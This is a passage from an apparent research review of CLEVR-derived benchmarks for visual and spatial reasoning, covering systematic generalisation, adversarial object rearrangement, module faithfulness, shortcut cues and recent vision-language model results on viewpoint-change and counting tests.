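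Correct programs are rarely available outside an artificial dataset, so other researchers tried to get systematic behaviour without a full set of them. Vani and colleagues gave module networks only 100 programs and used iterated learning, a method based on a theory of how human languages develop. At intervals during training, they replaced the program generator with a new one, which they trained briefly on the old one's programs. This training is too short for the new generator to copy every irregularity, so regular patterns are more likely to be passed on.

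With vector modules, this raised accuracy on `compare_mat` from 66.0% to 87.3% and on `or_mat` from 36.7% to 56.3%, but lowered it on `and_mat_spa` from 40.0% to 33.5%. Results again varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points on `or_mat` after iterated learning. Accuracy on standard CLEVR barely reflected these changes, rising only from 96.0% to 96.4%.

Bogin and colleagues used no programs. Their model estimates which objects in the picture each stretch of a question refers to, then combines neighbouring stretches into longer ones. For "the cube that is the same size as the sphere", it can find the sphere, then the things of the same size, then the cube among them. The model learns how to divide the question using only the final answers, though its object detector was trained on 5,000 scenes with labelled objects.

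This model averaged 96.1% on CLOSURE, with the ambiguous questions scored under both readings. The table compares it with the other systems. The first four CLOSURE scores and the score for vector modules with correct programs are averages of the seven original tests.

| System | Correct programs at test time | CLEVR | CLOSURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | no | 97.0% | 56.9% |
| MAC | no | 98.5% | 73.8% |
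| NS-VQA | no | 100% | 77.2% |
| Vector modules | no | 98.0% | 75.6% |
| Ordinary transformer | no | 97.4% | 57.4% |
| MDETR | no | 99.7% | 53.3% |
| Bogin and colleagues' model | no | 99.1% | 96.1% |
| Vector modules | yes | 98.0% | 94.4% |
| Transformer modules, tree layout | yes | 97.9% | 95.4% |

The CLEVR scores span three percentage points, while the CLOSURE scores span more than 40. MDETR is second on CLEVR and last on CLOSURE. A model that scores 99% on CLEVR may therefore handle nearly all of the new forms or fail on about half of the CLOSURE questions.

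Bogin and colleagues found the same thing when they changed parts of their own model. The model normally computes the meaning of each phrase without using the rest of the question. When they let each word's representation draw on the whole question, CLEVR accuracy stayed at about 99%, but CLOSURE accuracy on the development set fell from 96.1% to 87.5% and varied much more between runs. When they replaced the model's specialised operations with one general-purpose operation, CLOSURE accuracy fell to 83.8%. CLEVR accuracy again stayed at 99%, so CLEVR alone gave no reason to prefer the original design to either variant.

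Doing well on CLOSURE did not fully carry over to questions written by people. After fine-tuning on CLEVR-Humans, Bogin and colleagues' model scored 76.2%, about the same as FiLM and below MAC's 81.5%. Some of those questions, such as "What is the most common shape?", require steps that no phrase spells out, and a model that builds its answer phrase by phrase has no obvious point at which to carry them out.

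## Rearranged scenes and the steps behind correct answers

CoGenT tests systems on colour combinations left out of their training, and CLOSURE does the same with question forms. A system can also fail on familiar objects and questions if the objects are carefully positioned. Mouselinos and colleagues trained a second network to choose such positions, which lowered MDETR's accuracy from 99.7% to an average of between 93.7% and 98.5%, depending on how many questions the second network had to handle at once. Other researchers have examined the steps that lead to correct answers, with results that range from almost perfect to very poor.

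### Moving objects without changing the answer

The experiment pairs a trained CLEVR system with a network called the adversary. The adversary receives a question and the scene graph, then moves the objects to make the CLEVR system change its answer. For each object, it chooses one of seven shifts along each of the two horizontal axes. It cannot add, remove or recolour objects, or change the camera and lights. It has no access to the CLEVR system's internal workings and learns only from that system's answers.

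Software checks every new scene in two ways. First, it runs the question's functional program on the altered scene graph and rejects the scene unless the answer is the same as before. For the earlier question "What color is the sphere that is right of the metal thing that is behind the cube?", moving the gray cylinder from (1, 2) to (2, 2) is allowed because the blue sphere at (3, 1) is still the only sphere to the cylinder's right. Moving the green sphere from (0, −3) to (2.5, −3) would be rejected because two spheres would then be right of the cylinder and `unique` would fail.

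The second check applies CLEVR's own limits on positions, gaps between objects and visibility. Without it, the adversary learned to spread the objects so widely that large ones looked small in the picture.

The adversary learns by trial and error, using a method related to REINFORCE. It gets a reward of 1 for changing a right answer and 0.1 for changing an answer that was already wrong. The reward is −0.1 if the answer stays the same and −0.8 if the new scene is invalid.

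Mouselinos and colleagues trained a separate adversary for each group of 10, 100 or 1,000 randomly chosen examples, with thirty runs for each group size.

### Averages and worst cases

The table shows accuracy after the adversary moved the objects. The CLEVR scores are for the copies of the systems used in this experiment, some of which the researchers retrained.

| System | CLEVR | Average, groups of 10 | Average, 100 | Average, 1,000 | Worst group of 10 | Worst of 100 | Worst of 1,000 |
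|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation Network | 93.2% | 80.5% | 85.5% | 90.5% | 47.0% | 63.2% | 90.0% |
| FiLM | 96.2% | 83.9% | 89.1% | 93.8% | 48.0% | 75.6% | 90.8% |
| Johnson and colleagues' module network | 96.9% | 84.3% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 48.0% | 74.4% | 93.9% |
| Transparency by Design | 99.1% | 94.0% | 96.6% | 98.0% | 69.0% | 91.1% | 95.5% |
| MDETR | 99.7% | 93.7% | 96.1% | 98.5% | 60.0% | 86.4% | 94.5% |

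The worst-case figures for groups of 10 match each system's CLEVR accuracy multiplied by the share of answers that the adversary did not change. The 69% figure cannot be a raw score, because scores on ten questions are multiples of 10%. MDETR's 60% therefore means that the adversary changed four right answers out of ten, and Transparency by Design's 69% means that it changed three.

The worst of thirty groups will look bad even if every question is equally easy to attack. Suppose the adversary has a 6% chance of changing each of MDETR's answers, which matches the average drop in groups of 10. It would then change an average of 0.6 answers per group, but the worst of thirty groups would have two or three answers changed about nine times out of ten, for a score of 80% or 70%. It would have four or more changed only about 6% of the time. Picking the worst group can therefore account for most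 of the gap between MDETR's 93.7% and 60%. The rest may be because some questions are easier to attack than others.

The smaller drops in larger groups may mean that a system is stable on most questions, or that the adversary is less effective when it has to learn moves for a thousand questions at once. Mouselinos and colleagues point out that larger groups are harder for the adversary to train on, so a better adversary might push MDETR below 98.5%.

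### Whether the systems are easily fooled

Mouselinos and colleagues write in their abstract that CLEVR models "can easily be fooled" and that the results cast doubt on whether systems trained from data can reason without exploiting biases. On a milder reading, the best systems are largely stable but have a few weak points that a determined search can find.

Two of the paper's results favour the milder reading. In one, a random generator replaced the adversary and had up to 5,000 tries per question, on groups in which the adversary had already succeeded. It did not lower the accuracy of MDETR or Transparency by Design, and it lowered FiLM's by only 0.4%. In the other, the adversary worked from pictures instead of scene graphs, and MDETR averaged 99.7% in groups of 10 and 98.6% in groups of 100.

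A model can score highly on CLEVR and still be fooled by these attacks, because CLEVR measures accuracy on random scenes, while the adversary searches for scenes that CLEVR could produce but rarely would. "Easily fooled" is too strong for MDETR and Transparency by Design, since fooling them took a specially trained network with a full description of each scene. The phrase fits FiLM and the Relation Network better, as each lost about 13% of its accuracy in groups of 10.

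A system that compared positions correctly every time would not fail when objects were rearranged. These failures were most common in counting and existence questions, where choosing the rightmost object does not work as a shortcut. When Mouselinos and colleagues trained a Relation Network on rearranged scenes, it became only marginally more stable and did slightly worse on standard CLEVR.

### Learning every arrangement on a small grid

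With enough training scenes, a network could store the answer for every arrangement, like the look-up table discussed earlier. Mouselinos and colleagues tested how many arrangements a network must be trained on before it can handle the rest. They placed objects on a 7 × 7 grid, which allows 49² = 2,401 arrangements of two objects and 49³ = 117,649 of three. Four objects would allow 5,764,801, so they kept one of the four still, which reduced the number to 117,649.

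The Relation Network, FiLM and Transparency by Design were trained on part of each set and tested on the remaining arrangements. According to the slides by Mouselinos and colleagues, each set had one to ten questions, which took one or two reasoning steps. All three systems needed more training examples as the questions became more numerous and complex and, to a lesser extent, as the number of objects grew.

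A system that had learned to compare positions should not need training on most arrangements. If no two objects share a left-right or front-back position, CLEVR's relations distinguish only 4 arrangements of two objects, 36 of three and 576 of four. The growing need for examples suggests that the networks learned the relations piece by piece. But the training data was very narrow, and Kuhnle and colleagues found that FiLM could fail to learn spatial relations without a suitable mix of easier examples. The experiment is better evidence of how efficiently these designs learn than of what they have learned after training on 700,000 CLEVR questions.

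### Whether the errors come from seeing or reasoning

A rearranged scene could fool a system by making objects harder to recognise. Mouselinos and colleagues checked this in several ways:

- They ran a separate object detector on the scenes before and after the changes. It found the same objects and attributes each time.
- In a small experiment, people compared 20 pairs of scenes and judged whether the answer to a question had changed. They were right for 91% of the pairs with the same answer, all of which had fooled a system, and for 95% of the pairs with different answers.
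- They inspected examples of each system's attention or detected objects. MDETR still identified every object correctly. In Transparency by Design, the program stayed the same and the attention went wrong only in the last step, for instance by spreading to an irrelevant gray cube.

The first two checks show that the new scenes are not unusually hard to see, but they don't show that a model such as FiLM recognized their contents correctly. The third check covers only a few examples.

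Stronger evidence comes from a transformer the researchers built to receive the scene graph instead of the picture. Its accuracy fell from 96.8% to an average of 89.3% in groups of 10, and to 77% in the worst group. It had a correct description of every object, so poor vision cannot explain its errors. The adversary tended to fool it by placing objects close together, which suggests the transformer compared positions imprecisely.

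### Attention maps and the objects they should mark

A system can also give a stable, correct answer after taking a wrong step. The attention masks in the final version of Transparency by Design almost always marked the correct objects, but Mascharka and colleagues measured this only for the `Attention` modules, not the `Relate` modules. Their measurements still test relations indirectly, because an `Attention[sphere]` module that follows `Relate[right]` should mark only the spheres to the right.

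The masks also directly affect the computation, because `Attention` and `Query` modules cannot use anything a mask has removed. Mascharka and colleagues note that in some earlier networks a module could learn to ignore the attention passed to it. The final steps of Transparency by Design, including counting, don't produce masks, so they can't be checked in the same way.

Pictures that researchers calculate from a network after training are less reliable. Mascharka and colleagues made one for the step in a module network that locates a brown cylinder. The picture changed when they replaced a later module that identifies colour with one that identifies size, even though the step it depicted was the same.

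The results also depend on the method. One method that Arras and colleagues applied to the Relation Network measures each pixel's contribution relative to a blank image. With a blank image in CLEVR's average colour, 71% of the contribution fell on the right object, but with a black one, only 27% did. For questions with several steps, Arras and colleagues also used three different definitions of the relevant objects, because there is no single correct one.

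Steps that look clear to people may not tell them much about the system. *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) tested this on CLEVR with MAC and Stack-NMN, a new module network that can learn with or without example layouts. People saw the attention at each step and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. In a separate test, they guessed whether the system's hidden answer was right. Half of the answers were right.

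| System | CLEVR accuracy | Clarity | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, with example layouts | 96.5% | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 |
| Stack-NMN, without layouts | 93.0% | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 |
| MAC | 98.9% | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 |

The version rated clearest led to the fewest correct guesses, and its result is not clearly better than the 50% expected by chance. The researchers suspect that this version copies sensible-looking layouts that may not be how it solves the problem. But the difference between the two versions of Stack-NMN could also be due to chance.

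### Checking each module in CLEVR-Ref+

*CLEVR-Ref+* (Liu et al., 2019) uses CLEVR's scenes for a different task. A system has to mark the objects that a phrase describes, such as "the green cylinders to the left of the brown sphere", rather than answer a question. The functional program for each phrase gives the correct set of objects at every step, so researchers can check the intermediate results as well as the final one.

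Liu and colleagues adapted Johnson and colleagues' module network by adding a `Segment` module, which turns the last module's output into a mask of the marked objects. All the earlier modules produce output in the same format, so after training they could attach `Segment` to any of them and see what that module had selected. They compared the predicted and correct masks by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two masks share divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1.

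With correct programs, the network's final masks averaged 0.82. Phrases without relations scored 0.93, and phrases with spatial relations scored about 0.90 whether they had one, two or three. Phrases with a same-attribute relation scored 0.65. These results are better evidence that the network uses relative position than CLEVR's attribute questions are, because about two-thirds of the phrases in the dataset refer to more than one object, and a system that always chose the rightmost cube would miss the other objects.

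The intermediate masks were also accurate, except after `unique`. This module should pass on the one object it receives, but the IoU fell by 0.66 on average after it ran. Its output looked most like a selection of everything except the correct object. The IoU recovered after the next module, which is always `relate` or a same-attribute module.

Liu and colleagues think that `unique` had learned to prepare its output for the next module. `Segment` may also have misinterpreted that output, since no phrase ends with `unique` and `Segment` had never learned to process it. Either way, the output must have kept the object's location in some form, because the next module could use it. The modules had apparently learned to pass information in a form specific to them. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that similar extra information harmed tensor modules on CLOSURE.

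Liu and colleagues call their results the first direct, quantitative proof that neural modules behave as intended. That claim is fair for most of the modules, but not for `unique`. The network learned from masks of the correct objects, which contain more information about location than a one-word answer does, so the result may not apply to the version that answers questions.

They also tested 10,000 phrases that described nothing in the scene, a case that never occurred in training. The network correctly marked no pixels in just over a quarter of cases, and marked no more than eight in just over a third. In most of the remaining cases, it marked a larger area.

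### Modules that do another module's work

In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) found much larger problems outside CLEVR. They call a module faithful if it does the job its name describes. Their visual tests used NLVR2, a dataset of sentences about pairs of photographs. People marked the correct objects for each step in 536 examples.

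Given correct programs, one module network judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly. But its modules' outputs averaged only 0.11 on F1, a score that combines precision and recall, although 0.89 was possible with the object boxes available. For "All the dogs are black", a module named `find[dogs]` should mark every dog, and `filter[black]` should then keep the black ones. Instead, `find` could learn to mark only the black dogs itself, leaving `filter` nothing to remove.

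The main cause was a flexible `count` module with direct access to the image features. It could do the work of `find` and `filter` itself, so those modules got little useful feedback from wrong answers. When the researchers replaced it with a module that only added up the probabilities from the previous step, the F1 score rose to 0.28 and accuracy fell to 68.4%.

The best version scored 0.47 for faithfulness and 68.7% for accuracy. It used a more careful counting module, trained `find` and `filter` on labelled objects first, and prevented each module from using words meant for other modules. Without this last change, a module searching for llamas found none in one picture, apparently because the sentence also mentioned eating and the module searched only for llamas that were eating.

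Faithful modules did not always generalise better. On NLVR2, the least faithful network tended to do best on longer or newly combined programs. But on DROP, a dataset of questions about written passages, training some modules on their correct outputs raised the F1 score on questions with unfamiliar operations from 32.3 to 78.3.

These exact figures do not apply to CLEVR, whose objects are much easier to recognise and whose best systems are far more accurate. But the cause could exist in any network with flexible modules, because naming a module and putting it in the right place does not guarantee that it does the named job.

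### Right answers from a hidden cue

Even a map that marks the right object does not show which of the object's properties the system used. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) introduces CLEVR-Hans, a dataset of new scenes made with CLEVR's software, to study this problem. A system has to sort the scenes into classes instead of answering questions about them.

The smaller version has three classes. Scenes in the first contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always gray in the training and validation sets, but its colour is random in the test set. Scenes in the second contain a small metal cube and a small sphere, which is always metal in the training and validation sets but not always in the test set. The third class has no such hidden cue.

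| System | Validation, with the cues | Test, without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| CNN, corrected with maps of the relevant objects | 99.7% | 70.8% |
| Neuro-symbolic system | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| Neuro-symbolic system, corrected with the true class rules | 100% | 91.3% |

The neuro-symbolic system first lists the objects and their attributes, then uses a second network to choose the class. Its detector had learned from labelled CLEVR objects, but the second network still relied partly on the false cues.

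Training the CNN on which part of the image to use barely helped, because the gray cube was already the right object and the CNN needed to ignore its colour. In the neuro-symbolic system, colour is a separate entry in the list, so Stammer and colleagues could train it not to use gray. This raised accuracy on the first class from 53.0% to 83.5%, but overall accuracy rose by less than two points, which implies that the system got worse on the other classes.

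When designers supply the class rules, a system cannot learn the wrong rules from hidden cues. *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* (2021) describes a system that, like NS-VQA, did not need to learn the rules. It received them as logic programs and scored over 98% on every part of the smaller dataset.

CLEVR-Hans shows that 99.6% accuracy can depend heavily on the wrong property when the test data contains the same false cue as the training data. Standard CLEVR has no such cue because its generator chooses attributes at random, so this result does not show that FiLM or MAC used one.

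A system with the correct rules can still learn the wrong concepts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) calls this a reasoning shortcut and gives the example of a self-driving car that confuses pedestrians with red lights. The car may make no mistakes in training, then make poor decisions in new situations where the difference matters. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, reduced such errors by comparing each input with a few labelled examples, although they did not test the method on CLEVR.

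*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) warns that CLEVR and CLEVR-Hans usually come with labels for every concept, which makes it hard to tell whether a system would learn the right concepts without labels. NS-VQA, for example, learned attributes from labelled objects. Mao and colleagues' concept learner is a better test because it learned colours and shapes from answers alone. Its success suggests that CLEVR's questions are varied enough for a system to learn the right attributes from them.

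## Richer scenes, changed viewpoints and current vision-language models

All the tests so far use CLEVR's cubes, spheres and cylinders, seen from a single camera. Other datasets replace the shapes with vehicles, show objects in motion, use photographs, or ask how a scene would look from another viewpoint. The systems that nearly solved CLEVR scored much lower on the first of these datasets, even after training on them. Vision-language models (VLMs), which were not designed for CLEVR, have had more uneven results. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94% on questions about one CLEVR-style scene at a time, but 68% when the prompt contained twenty scenes.

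### Vehicles in place of cubes

*Super-CLEVR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaced CLEVR's shapes with 21 models of cars, buses, motorbikes, bicycles and aeroplanes. A vehicle's parts can have their own colours, so a blue car may have a green door. Half of the questions are about parts. The rest follows CLEVR, with three to ten objects on flat ground and questions generated from programs.

The dataset comes in versions that each change one thing:

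| What changes | Versions |
|---|---|
| Appearance | Plain vehicles, vehicles with differently coloured parts, or added textures such as stripes |
| Redundancy | Questions with no unnecessary description, a little, or as much as possible |
| Frequency | All shapes, colours and materials equally common, or a few much more common than the rest |
| Combinations | Any colour on any vehicle, or typical colours for each kind, similar to CoGenT |

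The question "What color is the large bus behind the cyan car?" includes unnecessary detail if the picture has only one bus. CLEVR mostly avoids such questions, but people often describe things in more detail than they need. The extra detail can cause an error, because a system that misjudges the cyan car's position may find no bus behind it.

Li and colleagues tested FiLM, MDETR, NS-VQA and Mao and colleagues' concept learner, and all four scored lower than on CLEVR. MDETR, for example, scored 82.7%, compared with 99.7% on CLEVR. NS-VQA and the concept learner, which work through a program, did better with redundant questions, while FiLM and MDETR did better with complicated appearance.

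The researchers also improved NS-VQA, which normally assigns each object one label before it runs the program. Suppose it gives a vehicle a 55% chance of being a bus and a 45% chance of being a truck. It will label the vehicle a bus, and if someone asks about the truck, it will find none. The new version keeps both probabilities and chooses the answer that is most likely over the whole program. It beat the other systems on three of the four kinds of change, which suggests that uncertain recognition had caused many of NS-VQA's errors.

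### Moving objects and photographs

*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) kept CLEVR's shapes but made them move and collide. The researchers used a physics simulator to produce 20,000 five-second videos. Descriptive questions ask what happens in a video, and the researchers left out any that could be answered from a single frame. Explanatory questions ask what caused an event, predictive questions ask what will happen next, and counterfactual questions ask what would have happened without a certain object.

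The table gives the 2019 scores. Questions in the last three columns have several options, and a system has to judge every option correctly.

| System | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.2% | 8.1% | 25.5% | 10.3% |
| Question-only LSTM | 34.7% | 13.6% | 23.2% | 3.1% |
| Johnson and colleagues' module network | 52.8% | 14.5% | 9.7% | 3.8% |
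| Transparency by Design | 79.5% | 3.8% | 6.5% | 4.4% |
| MAC (better of two versions) | 86.4% | 22.3% | 42.9% | 25.1% |

Transparency by Design scored 99.1% on CLEVR, but here it did worse than random guessing on every kind of question except descriptive ones. MAC did better, but on counterfactual questions it classified only 63.5% of the individual options correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

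These results are only weak evidence of whether the systems understood "left of". The researchers had to adapt networks designed for still pictures, and they gave the two module networks only 1,000 programs to learn from. Predicting a collision also takes some knowledge of how objects move, which a system cannot learn from CLEVR. But the results are evidence against any claim that a high CLEVR score shows a general ability to reason about what a system sees.

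GQA, which Hudson and Manning introduced in 2019, applies CLEVR's method to photographs. Its questions come from scene graphs of the photographs and have functional programs. MAC, their own system, scored 54.1%, compared with 89.3% for people and just over 40% for a network given only the questions.

Photographs differ from CLEVR images in many ways at once, so MAC's low score cannot be traced to any one difference. Photographs contain more kinds of object and more clutter, and the questions about them use a larger vocabulary. Some concepts also appear far more often than others. Li and colleagues note that "white" appears more than 50 times as often as "gold" in GQA. They designed Super-CLEVR to separate the effects of such differences.

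### General models on CLEVR questions

Kamali and Kordjamshidi found in 2025 that the small vision-language model InternVL2.5 can answer 90.3% of CLEVR questions correctly without further training. Other small models do much worse when a question combines two CLEVR questions.

In *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) built 33,723 test questions that require a model to compare, add or subtract two counts from a CLEVR picture. They also tested the steps separately. In one test the model only had to report the two counts, and in another it received the correct counts and had to work out the answer without the picture.

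| Model | Reports both counts | Solves from correct counts | Answers directly | Answers directly after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.3% | 94.5% | 37.5% | 93.7% |
| Molmo2-O-7B | 20.9% | 99.0% | 32.4% | 87.7% |

Even when Qwen2.5-VL got both separate steps right, it answered the direct question wrong 54% of the time. Fine-tuning on questions and answers corrected most of these errors without changing the part of the model that processes pictures, so that part must already have supplied most of the information needed for counting. However, the fine-tuning and test questions came from the same generator, so the last column shows in-distribution scores.

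Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in the open-source project *R1-V*, tested whether this kind of training carries over to other objects. They used reinforcement learning to train the two-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL model on CLEVR counting questions. After 100 training steps, its accuracy on 200 counting questions about Super-CLEVR's vehicles rose from 48.0% to 82.5%. The margin of error is about five points at the higher score, so the gain is too large to be explained by chance. Practice in counting simple shapes can therefore help a model count vehicles, which it had probably learned to recognise before the experiment. The result is not evidence that skill with spatial relations transfers.

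### Imagining the scene from another side

A system that knows where the objects in a CLEVR scene are should also be able to work out what is "left" or "behind" for someone on the other side of the scene. *CVT-Bench* (Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 5,703 questions about 100 scenes made with CLEVR's software. A second set uses 100 real indoor scenes.

The model receives one picture, with a numbered tag on each object. A typical question asks how one object would stand relative to another if the camera moved 90 degrees around the scene, but the model gets no picture from the new position. The questions cover camera positions every 45 degrees around a full circle, plus a view from above, and 1,284 of them are about the original view. An answer has to list every relation that holds, such as "right" and "front".

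In the example scene from earlier sections, the gray cylinder stands at (1, 2) and the blue sphere at (3, 1). Subtracting the cylinder's position from the sphere's gives (2, −1), so the sphere is to the right of the cylinder and in front of it. If the camera moves to the right-hand side of the scene, a difference of (*x*, *y*) becomes (*y*, −*x*). If it moves to the far side instead, (*x*, *y*) becomes (−*x*, −*y*).

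| Camera position | Difference | Sphere relative to cylinder |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, −1) | right and in front |
| Right-hand side (quarter turn) | (−1, −2) | left and in front |
| Far side (half turn) | (−2, 1) | left and behind |

A half turn reverses every relation. A quarter turn is harder because it swaps the left-right and front-behind directions, so "in front" becomes "left" and "right" becomes "in front". A simple program that applied these rules to the correct relations answered every question correctly.

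The researchers tested five VLMs and scored them by F1, which here gives partial credit when an answer contains only some of the right relations. With one scene at a time, the models averaged 82.1% on the CLEVR-style questions. They scored 16.6 points higher on the seen view than on the average of the other views. Given the number of questions of each kind, these figures imply a score of about 95% on the seen view. On the imagined turns from 45 to 315 degrees, the models averaged 73.9%.

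The models listed exactly the right relations for 81.8% of questions about half turns but for only 57.3% of those about quarter turns. When they listed two relations for a quarter turn and got the answer wrong, it usually resembled the simpler pattern of the seen view or a half turn.

Misreading the picture does not explain all the errors, because many of the models' answers about quarter turns contradicted their own answers about the view they were shown. Vellamcheti and colleagues took each model's answers about the shown view as correct and used the rules above to derive the matching answers for the other views. The models' actual answers agreed with these 93.6% of the time for half turns but only about 65% for quarter turns.

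### Persistence and possible layouts

A model could do well on average and still give answers that do not fit together, so CVT-Bench includes two further measures. The first, persistence, follows the same pair of objects through questions about different views. It compares how often the model gets a whole run of these questions right with how often it would if its errors were unrelated:

persistence = Σ(*observed* − *independent*) / Σ(*maximum* − *independent*)

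The calculations cover runs of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 questions. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on each of two views. If its errors on the two views were unrelated, it would get both right for 64% of pairs. The highest possible figure is 80%. If it gets both right for 72%, its persistence for that run is (72 − 64) / (80 − 64), or 0.5.

The second measure is whether a single layout could make all of a model's answers about a scene true. If a model places A to the right of B in two opposite views, no layout satisfies both answers, because left and right swap between those views.

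Vellamcheti and colleagues then put 20 unrelated scenes and their questions into a single prompt. GPT-5.2 received only 10, because its longer responses were cut off. The table gives the results for models that received pictures, first with one scene per prompt and then with several.

| Model | F1 | Persistence | Scenes with a possible layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.2% / 68.2% | 0.64 / 0.08 | 97% / 1% |
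| GPT-5.2 (10 scenes) | 80.3% / 77.8% | 0.53 / 0.35 | 63% / 38% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 73.3% / 54.3% | 0.20 / 0.02 | 7% / 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 OS | 71.8% / 53.5% | 0.18 / 0.01 | 9% / 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.0% / 45.9% | 0.24 / 0.02 | 8% / 0% |

The layout measure is strict, because each scene has about 57 questions and one contradiction is enough to fail. Reversing just 1% of the relations in the correct answers at random left only 36% of scenes with a possible layout. Low scores on this measure therefore don't mean that a model's answers were mostly inconsistent. Averaged over all models and input formats, about 89% of the constraints could be satisfied together with one scene at a time, and about 75% with several.

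The same strictness makes Gemini's 97% more impressive. Its answers contained errors but almost always fitted a single layout, as they would if it had misplaced an object and then reasoned consistently from that position. Some of its errors may also have been missing relations, which cannot cause a contradiction.

Prompt length alone does not explain Gemini's near-total failure with 20 scenes. On a sample of 15 scenes, its F1 was 69.5% when the other 19 scenes in the prompt had spatial questions of their own, and 88.3% when the researchers replaced those scenes with irrelevant text of the same length. Keeping the other scenes but limiting their questions to properties such as colour and shape helped Qwen 3.5 OS but not Gemini.

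Some of the weaker models also had trouble with the picture itself. Qwen 3.5 OS improved from 71.8% to 85.2% when it received a list of objects and their bounding boxes instead of the picture, and the share of scenes with a possible layout rose from 9% to 51%. Gemini did slightly worse with the list.

Three people each answered about 180 questions on three of the CLEVR-style scenes. They averaged 84.9% overall and 83.7% on the views they had to imagine, slightly above the five models' average of 79.9% on the same scenes. Gemini scored 94.2% over all 100 scenes, which suggests that it may have done better than these three people when given one scene at a time. The human test was too small to give a reliable measure of human accuracy, and it did not include 20 scenes at once.

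### What a model contains and what it uses

Researchers can also look for information inside a model. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave three VLMs 2,400 CLEVR pictures, along with blurred or noisy copies. They asked the models whether each picture contained a certain object, such as a gray rubber cube, and told them to reply in one word.

They then trained probes, which are small, separate classifiers, to predict facts about the picture from the numbers that each layer of the model computes as it produces that word. The probes almost perfectly recovered the colour, size, material and shape of the object the question was about. They were nearly as accurate on the attributes and number of the other objects, even though the question did not mention those objects.

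The exception was the object's position, given as one of nine squares in a 3 × 3 grid, which was harder to recover with the probes. This matters for spatial reasoning because comparing objects' positions requires information about where they are. But the question did not require a position, and the probes covered only the point where the model begins its answer. The model may represent positions elsewhere, or in a form that a simple probe cannot recover.

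A successful probe shows only that information is present, and the model may never use it. If the question is whether there is a blue sphere, and the picture has just one, the sphere's material doesn't affect the answer. A probe can still read the material because it learned to do so from examples that the researchers labelled. Fedzechkina and colleagues also distinguish available information from information that affects an answer.

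A researcher can test whether a model uses a fact by changing the numbers that encode it and seeing whether the answer changes to match. For example, they could alter the numbers that encode the sphere's position so that the sphere appears to be on the other side of the cube. If the model then answered "left" instead of "right", that would be much better evidence that it had used the position. Wang and colleagues found a related problem with counting. Their models often reported the right counts when asked but gave wrong answers to questions that depended on those counts.

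### Wider spatial tests in 2025 and 2026

*REM* (Thompson, Garcia-Lopez and Bisk, 2025) used coloured shapes much like CLEVR's, but showed them in a series of pictures from a moving camera. On a set of 154 questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 80.1% and people scored 97.8%. The model answered all 38 questions about left and right correctly, but these were the easiest of their kind because they only covered objects that never changed sides as the camera moved. It did worse on counting (72.5%) and comparing numbers (64.1%), which required it to recognise when two pictures showed the same object.

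Results on photographs depend heavily on the questions. Hoehing, Rushe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science*, took new photographs and paired them with captions that differ only in where the objects are, such as "A chair to the left of a table" and "A table to the left of a chair". Models that answered immediately did about as well as guessing. Models trained to reason step by step before answering, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came close to a perfect score.

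Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *SPATIALAB*, found a much larger gap between models and people on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. The best model, InternVL3.5-72B, scored 54.9%, while people scored 87.6%. The pictures contain about 21 objects on average, more than half of them partly hidden, and the questions also cover navigation, size and whether things would fall over. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier. Together they suggest that the best models of that year could tell which of two objects was on the left but had much more trouble with crowded scenes.

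Newer models perform much better. The broadest recent results come from VisRO, a set of 24 visual tasks that Han, Lu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *AdaLoop*. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the standard version and 80.6% on a version with unfamiliar settings. The table gives the three best models' scores on both versions, for all 24 tasks and for five of the tasks.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
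|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a block structure after it turns | 90.0% / 91.7% | 83.3% / 70.0% | 48.3% / 33.3% |
| Choose the view from a given side | 100% / 100% | 93.3% / 88.3% | 95.0% / 96.7% |
| Count objects in overlapping groups | 88.3% / 73.3% | 98.3% / 88.3% | 86.7% / 63.3% |
| Compare distances through a maze | 78.3% / 61.7% | 63.3% / 35.0% | 50.0% / 21.7% |
| Read overlapping symbols | 55.0% / 33.3% | 81.7% / 53.3% | 36.7% / 16.7% |
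| All 24 tasks | 92.6% / 80.6% | 87.6% / 73.0% | 71.3% / 48.7% |

GPT-6 Astra did very well on the two tasks that involve other viewpoints, an area where earlier models were weak on CVT-Bench. However, unlike CVT-Bench, these tasks let a model choose among candidate pictures. Each task also has only 60 questions per version, so one answer changes a score by 1.7 points, and there is no human score for comparison.

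### Why "unseen" is hard to establish

For the models in the table, VisRO's "unfamiliar" settings may be no less familiar than the standard ones. Han and colleagues defined them relative to the data they used to train their own systems, and GPT-6 Astra was not trained on that data for the experiment. Many of these settings are also harder. In the task with turning structures, for example, the standard version has at most 28 cubes and the unfamiliar one has 30 to 42. A lower score on the unfamiliar version may therefore be due to larger scenes rather than new ones.

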